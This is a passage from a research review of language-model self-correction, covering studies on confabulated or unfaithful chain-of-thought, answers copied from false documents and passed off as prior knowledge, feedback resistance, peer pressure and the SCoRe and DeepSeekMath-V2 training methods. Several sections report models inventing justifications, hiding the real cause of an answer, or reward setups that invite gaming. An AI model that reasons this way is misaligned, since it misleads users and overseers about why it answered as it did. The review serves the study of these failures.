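| Sport | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| Order of objects | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 | 6.4 | 32.4 |

On the first two tasks, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The probes did worst on the object-ordering task, where reasoning helped and the models presumably worked out more of the answer as they wrote. This fits the idea that models settle some questions in advance. However, a probe may instead detect information in the question that will later determine the answer. For instance, if a sentence mentions an iPhone at the battle of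 Iwo Jima, a probe could predict the answer once the model has registered both details, even if the model has not yet drawn the conclusion.

The last column bears on the final step of the proposed process. The models hardly needed their reasoning to spot anachronisms, yet a misleading version of it reversed 68% of their right answers. So reasoning already in the text can be strong enough evidence to override an early leaning. The same result counts against a firm commitment, because a firmly committed model would not change its answer so easily. However, GPT-5 wrote the misleading parts, and the models' own justifications may be more or less persuasive.

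To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the models' activity at every token of the reply. This steering reversed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering was still active when the models wrote their final answers, so it may have pushed them directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision.

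They then had GPT-5-mini judge the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering had caused. In one reply, the steered model supported its conclusion by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call reasoning a confabulation if it contains a false premise and the conclusion follows from it. In a random sample of 200 replies, GPT-5-mini classified 47 (23.5%) as confabulations. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. It classified the reasoning in the remaining five as sound, although their answers were wrong. On a second pass, it gave 81.5% of the replies the same label and classified 41 as confabulations.

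So in roughly a fifth to a quarter of these cases, the false claims fitted the imposed answer. Even then, the order of events is uncertain. The steering might have fixed the answer first, leaving the model to invent support for it. Or it might have changed what the model wrote about Messi, and the model then reasoned correctly from a false premise. In the second case, the reasoning did produce the answer, so the mistake would be an honest error caused by the steering. The 40 replies with true premises and the wrong conclusion are better evidence that the answer did not depend on the reasoning. But they are poor examples of a justification that hides an error, because anyone who checked the logic would notice it.

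These figures also come from deliberately disturbed models, so they provide little evidence of how often models confabulate in normal use. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model in the study, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than steering in a random direction.

### Contradictory answers and prior beliefs

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 undisturbed models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time arguing that the comparison means little for places on different continents.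 In 200 attempts at each question, it said no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and the error was in the direction of the lean. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

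Besides switching arguments, the models altered facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two answers. As in the stocking study, the researchers can see an influence that the explanation never mentions, in this case the lean towards one answer. But Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled whether the answer or the altered facts came first. The wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer. The model would then be inconsistent without justifying a decision already made.

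The same researchers found a related fault on hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes used a plainly illogical step to reach an answer that happened to be right, then presented the answer as proven. When given the same step in a separate conversation, they classified it as illogical, so they were able to detect the fault but didn't do so while writing. It would be useful to know whether this also happens with steps that lead to wrong answers, since self-correction has to catch those.

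Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) examined how a model's prior belief shapes the reasoning that follows. They defined this belief as the probabilities the model gave to the answer options without reasoning, and treated it as strong when one option had most of the probability. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, but focused their analysis on Mistral-7B's results on CommonSenseQA.

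When Mistral's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, focused on its preferred answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning also supported the original answer more often. When the model started out confidently wrong, it seldom reached the correct answer after reasoning. Most of those failures occurred because its reasoning supported the wrong option and it then chose that option. When its belief was weak, the model sometimes chose an answer that its reasoning did not support.

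These results support the second step, in which the model writes reasoning that favours an answer it already has. They don't show that the model invented the reasoning for that purpose. If Mistral had learned something false about the subject, that would make it confidently wrong before reasoning and would also appear in the reasoning. A model that is confidently right should also write short reasoning that reaches the answer it started with.

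### Answers that follow a false document

Researchers can also detect invented justification by supplying the cause of the answer themselves. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models, some of which were the same model with reasoning mode on and off, a document containing a wrong answer to a factual question. If a model adopted that answer, the document was almost certainly the reason, so a claim to have already known the answer would be a confabulation.

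An automatic search found such claims in 3.6% of DeepSeek-R1's answers that followed the document, between 4.2% and 6.2% for six other models, and 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. In one answer, Llama supported a false document by inventing a village called The Hague in Nebraska. Manual review showed that about 40% of the flagged answers were false alarms. Correcting for that lowers Llama's rate to about 9% and the others' to between 2% and 4%.

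Jeripity Venkata therefore calls the original rates upper bounds, but they could also be too low. The search looked for phrases such as "I know" near the wrong answer, so it would have missed a model that invented supporting facts without claiming to know them. About two thirds of the answers also appear to have come from prompts that told the models to use only the document. A model given that instruction has no need to pretend that it knew the answer, so the rate could be considerably higher among models that were free to choose.

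The study also compared a model's reasoning when it accepted the false answer under one prompt with its reasoning when it rejected that answer under another. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when both prompts led to the same answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki under both prompts as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it went along with the document's claim that he was a politician under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

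The similarity measure mostly reflects shared subject matter, so a high score doesn't show that the reasoning has no bearing on the decision. Two texts about the same astronomer will score as similar even if a "not" in one of them reverses its conclusion. The prompts also differed, which could account for the change of answer. One presented the document as a source the user had found, while the other warned that it might contain errors and asked for the model's own knowledge. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, although most of the others had too few of these pairs for a reliable test.

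### Explaining an error without better judgement

Models might repeat fewer mistakes if they could explain them accurately. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models typed copies of three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness. Each model had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, which the less accurate models usually attributed to one of the older writers. After each attempt, Lee revealed the true writers and asked the model to explain its choices.

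The table shows accuracy and average confidence when the models received no information about where the texts came from. Random matching would score 33%. The last column counts explanations that contain a form of the word "stereotype", including those from attempts with extra information or instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
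| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes by far the most often, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own errors doesn't indicate how well it judges. DeepSeek's poor accuracy gave it more errors to explain, but GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and mentioned stereotypes in only two explanations. The difference must come mainly from how the two models write about errors.

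The general conclusion still depends heavily on one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models mentioned stereotypes more often. All the results come from three short texts. The study shows that a model can describe a plausible fault in its reasoning and still judge badly in general. But every attempt began a new conversation, so no model could use its explanation, and the study can't show that giving one fails to improve the next answer or makes it worse. Weatherhead and colleagues did test a second attempt after a written explanation, and their models often broke the same rule again.

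A language model can also succeed at a task while explaining its actions wrongly, or fail despite a correct explanation. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune a compiler, software that translates programs into machine instructions, and separately tune the settings for training another model. In the compiler task, successful changes were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. In the training task, correct explanations were 30 points more common than successful changes. The training result resembles the low recovery rates reported earlier, where knowing what was wrong didn't produce a repair. Because the tasks differ in many ways, the experiment doesn't show why the gap reversed.

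### Confidence and the length of reasoning

If models treat their own justifications as evidence, writing more of them should raise confidence even when accuracy stays the same. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget could raise small models' confidence without a matching rise in accuracy on tasks designed to make reasoning go wrong. Suppose a larger budget raised accuracy from 60% to 65% and average confidence from 70% to 90%. The model's overconfidence would grow from 10 points to 25, and a stopping rule based on its confidence would accept more wrong answers.

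The paper presents the drift as an observation that varies with model size, not as a general law. Confabulation is also only one possible cause. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to state an answer, and Gemma's confidence rose after it saw an answer without a justification. An experiment can't show whether the justification or the answer raised the confidence unless it separates the two.

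Arcuschin and colleagues found one case where more reasoning seemed to produce more justification for bad answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information when its budget was short, but invented reasons for a yes or no when its budget was long. The rates are so low, however, that the difference involves very few questions.

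### How to separate confabulation from anchoring and honest error

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by having a model revise the same wrong answers after seeing different parts of its first reply. For each explanation, the table shows how many errors the model should repair if that explanation alone is true.

| What the model sees | Anchoring | Confabulation | Honest error |
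|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Many | Many | Few |
| Question and first answer | Few | Many | Few |
| Question, first answer and justification | Few | Few | Few |

Adding the justification to the answer should make self-correction worse if confabulation is the cause, but change nothing if the cause is anchoring on the answer. A model that made an error because it learned something false tends to repeat it whatever it sees. Kumaran and colleagues compared the first two rows for bare answers, although they reported changes of mind, not repairs. Cox and colleagues altered the justification, but before the model had given a final answer. Neither experiment compared the second row with the third.

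A difference between those rows would still not prove confabulation, because it could come from snowballing, in which the model sees an ordinary arithmetic slip in its earlier solution and reuses the wrong number. The experiment therefore needs errors with a known cause. Researchers could put a hint towards a wrong option in the first prompt and select questions that the model gets wrong with the hint and right without it. They would keep the cases where the justification doesn't mention the hint, then delete the hint before asking the model to revise. If the model fixed fewer of these errors when it could see its justification than when it couldn't, the justification would be keeping it from noticing errors that it was able to correct.

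Detecting a drop in the recovery rate from 40% to 30% would take about 350 wrong answers in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same questions. The researchers would also have to run every condition on answers that were right at first, because a sound justification can keep the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Hiding all justifications might therefore raise both the recovery rate and the harm rate, which could lower accuracy on a test where the model already gets most questions right.

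## What outside feedback and training change

Seeing which remedies work helps explain why models fail to self-correct. If a model fixes its errors once it is reliably told which answers are wrong, it was failing to detect them. If it keeps making the same errors after accurate feedback, either it can't produce the right answer or something keeps it from giving up the wrong one. With Tao and colleagues' oracle, every model left more than half of its errors uncorrected after learning about them, which suggests that detection is only part of the problem. But that oracle only told models whether their answers were right, and outside feedback can also explain what went wrong.

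### Comments from users and results from tests

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without a comment on the flawed response. The table shows the percentage of revisions that resolved the flaw, for 2,000 responses with planted flaws and 1,000 with natural ones.

| Model | Planted, no comment | Planted, with comment | Natural, no comment | Natural, with comment |
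|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 86.3 | 95.6 | 70 | 89 |
| Small | 42.7 | 77.9 | 26 | 53 |

The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had more issues left to fix. Of the natural issues that each model failed to resolve alone, comments produced a net improvement of 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one. So the small model's difficulty went beyond noticing the issue. A comment may also reveal a preference that nobody could infer from the response, so part of the gain comes from new information about what the user wanted.

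Extra attempts can also raise accuracy without useful feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback, using 13 open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. A "student" model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a "teacher" model commented on each wrong answer without seeing the solution. The tests were olympiad mathematics, programming problems from Codeforces, language puzzles from BBEH, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The table shows the average gain in percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth.

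| Test | Retries without comments | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Every episode ended as soon as the answer was right, so even the plain retries relied on an oracle, and a right answer could never be changed to a wrong one. Choosing the best teacher for each student after seeing the results also inflates the last column somewhat. Still, good comments clearly improved results beyond what retries and the model's own comments achieved.

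On Codeforces, the teacher also saw how many tests the program had passed and details of the first failure. When a model commented on its own program with this information, it gained 6 points more than from plain retries. On Omni-MATH, which had no test results, self-commentary gained 4 points more than plain retries. The extra information from running the code may therefore have added little beyond the verdict that the program was wrong, although the two sets of problems are too different for a firm comparison. Also giving Gemma 4 teachers a correct program raised average accuracy over the ten attempts only from 54.7% to 55.6%.

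The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. Acting on feedback was also a different skill from answering well on the first try. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tests, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished higher.

### Errors that survive accurate feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the feedback writer, GPT-4.1 mini, almost all the information it could need. A solver model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini read the solver's attempts, the correct answer and, where available, a complete worked solution. It had to explain the mistake without giving the answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

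The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- exams covering many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro)
- difficult science questions (GPQA)
- five-digit multiplication, once with ordinary arithmetic and once with the rules of base 16

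Jiang and colleagues compared each result with a target, the accuracy a solver would reach if it fully used the feedback. The target is lower when the feedback is poor.

Every solver levelled off below its target, usually after improving rapidly in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver exceeded 20% accuracy when multiplying in base 16.

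Llama 4 Maverick scored higher when the feedback included explanations than when it said only that the answer was wrong: 73.3% versus 46.7% on AIME, and 96.5% versus 85.9% on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even without explanations. Maverick must therefore have kept choosing options that the feedback had already ruled out, unless the scoring program misread many of its answers.

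To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the errors that the two Claude models still made after all the rounds. Its labels agreed with human judgement on 96% of a sample. The table gives percentages of the remaining errors, starting with the model without extended thinking.

| Task | Solver resisted the feedback | Feedback was poor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 / 62.8 | 28.0 / 30.8 | 7.4 / 6.4 |
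| GPQA | 100 / 85.7 | 0 / 14.3 | 0 / 0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 / 71.7 | 25.0 / 28.3 | 2.6 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

"Resistance" is a misleading name for some of these failures, because it covers both solvers that reject a valid correction and solvers that accept one but can't carry it out. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published breakdown omits it. Low scores on base-16 multiplication seem to reflect inability more than rejection of corrections.

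One of the paper's examples is also debatable. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, citing the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. In the feedback, Scout was instructed to look for the crop that came first, without being told outright that wheat was wrong, and it repeated its answer.

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop the Llama 4 models from repeating answers by changing the sampling method. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though not to the target. Some of the failure therefore came from repetition, which a program can prevent without improving the model's judgement.

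In an earlier version of *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang and colleagues found no link between resistance to correction and the average token probability of the solver's first answer. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference measures confidence using semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. By that measure, confident answers were more resistant to correction. This fits the commitment to a first answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured, but honest errors could produce the same pattern.

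The loop told the solver about every error and continued until the answer was right, so neither undetected errors nor stopping too soon can explain the remaining failures. Ignoring how much computation revision takes can't explain them either, since the experimenters chose the number of rounds. That leaves commitment to the first answer, which confabulation might strengthen, and an inability to do better.

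### When other models agree

Outside information can also be wrong. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models adopted false answers from documents, so adding retrieved text to a prompt can make correct answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured both effects in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using other models' opinions as the outside information.

Four open-weight models each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw six simulated peers' answers, without reasons, and answered again. The peers were all right, all agreed on one wrong answer, or were split, with three giving the right answer and three giving different wrong ones. The table shows the harm and recovery rates in percent.

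| Model | Harm, split peers | Harm, all wrong | Recovery, split peers | Recovery, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Combined | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

The harm rate was 47.3 points higher when all the peers gave the same wrong answer than when they were split, while the recovery rate was only 18.8 points higher when they all gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the baseline exaggerates the difference because the right answer already had the most support among the split peers. When a model's first answer was wrong, it switched to the peers' wrong answer 56.8% of the time if all six agreed on it, and to the right answer 51.5% of the time if all six gave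 that. So on questions of similar difficulty, unanimous peers were about equally persuasive whether they were right or wrong, and Qwen followed the group almost every time.

Asking again also had a large effect by itself. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers, even at temperature zero.

Qu and colleagues tried two prompts that might have made the models more selective. One asked for step-by-step reasoning both before and after the peers' answers. It cut the harm rate when peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also lowered the recovery rate when peers were split or unanimously right. (The baselines differ slightly from those in the table because they include trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".) The model's first reasoning stayed in the conversation, where it could help the model resist bad advice but could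 also help it defend a wrong answer against good advice. We would expect this if the model were confabulating, although honest but mistaken reasoning would have the same effect.

The other prompt asked the model to reflect on its revised answer and change it if necessary. Harm with unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and recovery with unanimous right peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Each rate fell by about 36% of its original value, so the prompt blocked good and bad changes in nearly the same proportion. It mostly made models return to their first answers. Neither prompt gave the models a new way to check which answer was right. All four models were small, so larger ones might use the extra reasoning better.

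### Why imitating corrections failed

Training might teach a model to be selective where prompts did not. One approach is to train it on examples of successful corrections, as Tsui did with 5,306 traces. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, shows why this often works poorly and proposes an alternative called SCoRe. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. Every figure is a percentage of all 500, so the last two columns are not recovery and harm rates.

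| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
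| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The model trained only on its successful corrections changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before, perhaps because every example began with a mistake. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged made it cautious about revising, and when these were added to the paired examples, the model stopped correcting anything. The researchers use the term "behaviour collapse" for a model that learns to give the best first answer it can and then not change it.

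The errors in the training examples also differed from the errors that the trained model later made. In a coding version of the experiment, training on paired examples raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

### Rewarding improvement

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own current errors. It writes an answer and a revision, a program checks them against the answer key, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The key is available only during training. But collapse remains a danger, since a model can also score well on the training problems by learning the right first answers and repeating them. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

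1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can then improve its score only by learning to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improving from the first to the second.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Ignoring the penalties for drift, the second stage rewards

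r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, a recovery earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and a harmful flip earns −1. Whatever the first answer was, a right second answer is worth 3 more than a wrong one. The bonus therefore makes revision matter more without making harmful flips count more than recoveries. In the terms used earlier, λ is still 1.

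When α is above 1, the formula gives a higher total if the model gets the first answer wrong and then corrects it than if it gets both right. The model trained with SCoRe evidently didn't learn to get first answers wrong on purpose in mathematics, where its first answers improved by 7.4 points.

### Better first answers and better corrections

SCoRe raised accuracy after revision from 41.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 23 points. Of these, 7.4 came from better first answers, 14.4 from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The original model repaired 23 problems and spoiled 79, while the trained one repaired 29 and spoiled 7. The harm rate, which counts only problems the model first got right, fell from 30% to 2.3%; the 15.8% and 1.4% at the start of the report are shares of all problems. So in mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone,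 and unlike the reflection prompt, it did so without losing repairs.

The pattern was different in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained with SCoRe on one set of problems and tested on another, HumanEval. After training, it repaired 15.2% of all programs, up from 7.9%, and spoiled 3.0%, down from 4.9%. Its first answers were correct 52.4% of the time, down from 53.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from repairs, although the increase in repairs amounts to only about a dozen of HumanEval's 164 problems.

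Training the mathematics model only on its first answers produced better first answers than SCoRe did, but the model still could not improve them by revising. Its accuracy fell from 61.8% on the first answer to 59.4% after revision. That loss of 2.4 points was still much smaller than the original model's 11.2, so some of the improvement in revision came without any training in correction. When the bonus was removed from SCoRe, the gain from revision was 2.6 points instead of 4.4, a difference of nine problems that could be due to chance.

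SCoRe also did better than self-consistency with the same number of solutions. Voting among 32 separate answers gained 7.4 points, while voting after revising each of 16 answers once gained 10.5. The researchers trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

Of the three candidate causes, SCoRe most directly addresses cost perception, because the model loses reward in training for changing a correct answer to an incorrect one. Unlike *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, it doesn't penalise computation, and unlike DASH, it doesn't target answers abandoned within a reasoning trace. It also doesn't reward the model for accurately assessing whether its answer is right.

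### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained that kind of judgement directly. Their model writes mathematical proofs, which usually have no final answer to compare with a key. Before this training, a model that had just written a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair flaws once the verifier pointed them out, so detection was a large part of the problem. The training has three parts:

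1. Experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learns to list the faults in a proof and predict its score.
2. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to judge whether the faults on that list exist and justify the score.
3. A generator learns to write a proof and then grade it, with the verifier and meta-verifier supplying the reward.

A verifier trained only to give the right score could invent faults in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward, which is close to confabulation. Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Still, the result shows that a model's explanations can become more faithful to the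 proof without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

If the required format is correct, the generator's reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave itself, and m is the quality of its self-analysis. With a perfect analysis, a generator that admits its proof is worthless earns 0.24. If it claims full marks for the same proof, it earns nothing. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so admitting faults is worthwhile but fixing them is worth more.

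In use, the generator revises its proof until it gives the proof full marks or runs out of attempts, so its stopping rule depends on a trained estimate of correctness. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof scores rose substantially as the limit went from one attempt to eight. The proofs the generator rated highest also scored above average. But the final verifier assigned these scores, and the generator had learned to satisfy verifiers of the same kind. More attempts also gave the generator more room to write, which mattered because many first attempts ran out of space at 128,000 tokens.

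The contest results are stronger evidence because human experts graded the proofs. Shao and colleagues used far more computation for the contests, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each proof 64 times. They refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores reflect better first proofs and selection among many candidates as well as correction, so they don't show how much correction contributed.

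Shao and colleagues do not report recoveries and harmful flips separately. The stopping rule should limit harmful flips, because the model revises a sound proof only if it scores the proof too low. If the model gave a flawed proof full marks, though, revision would end with the flaw still there. In the contests, the model usually identified the real faults in proofs that fell short, but it had 64 analyses of each proof instead of a single self-assessment.
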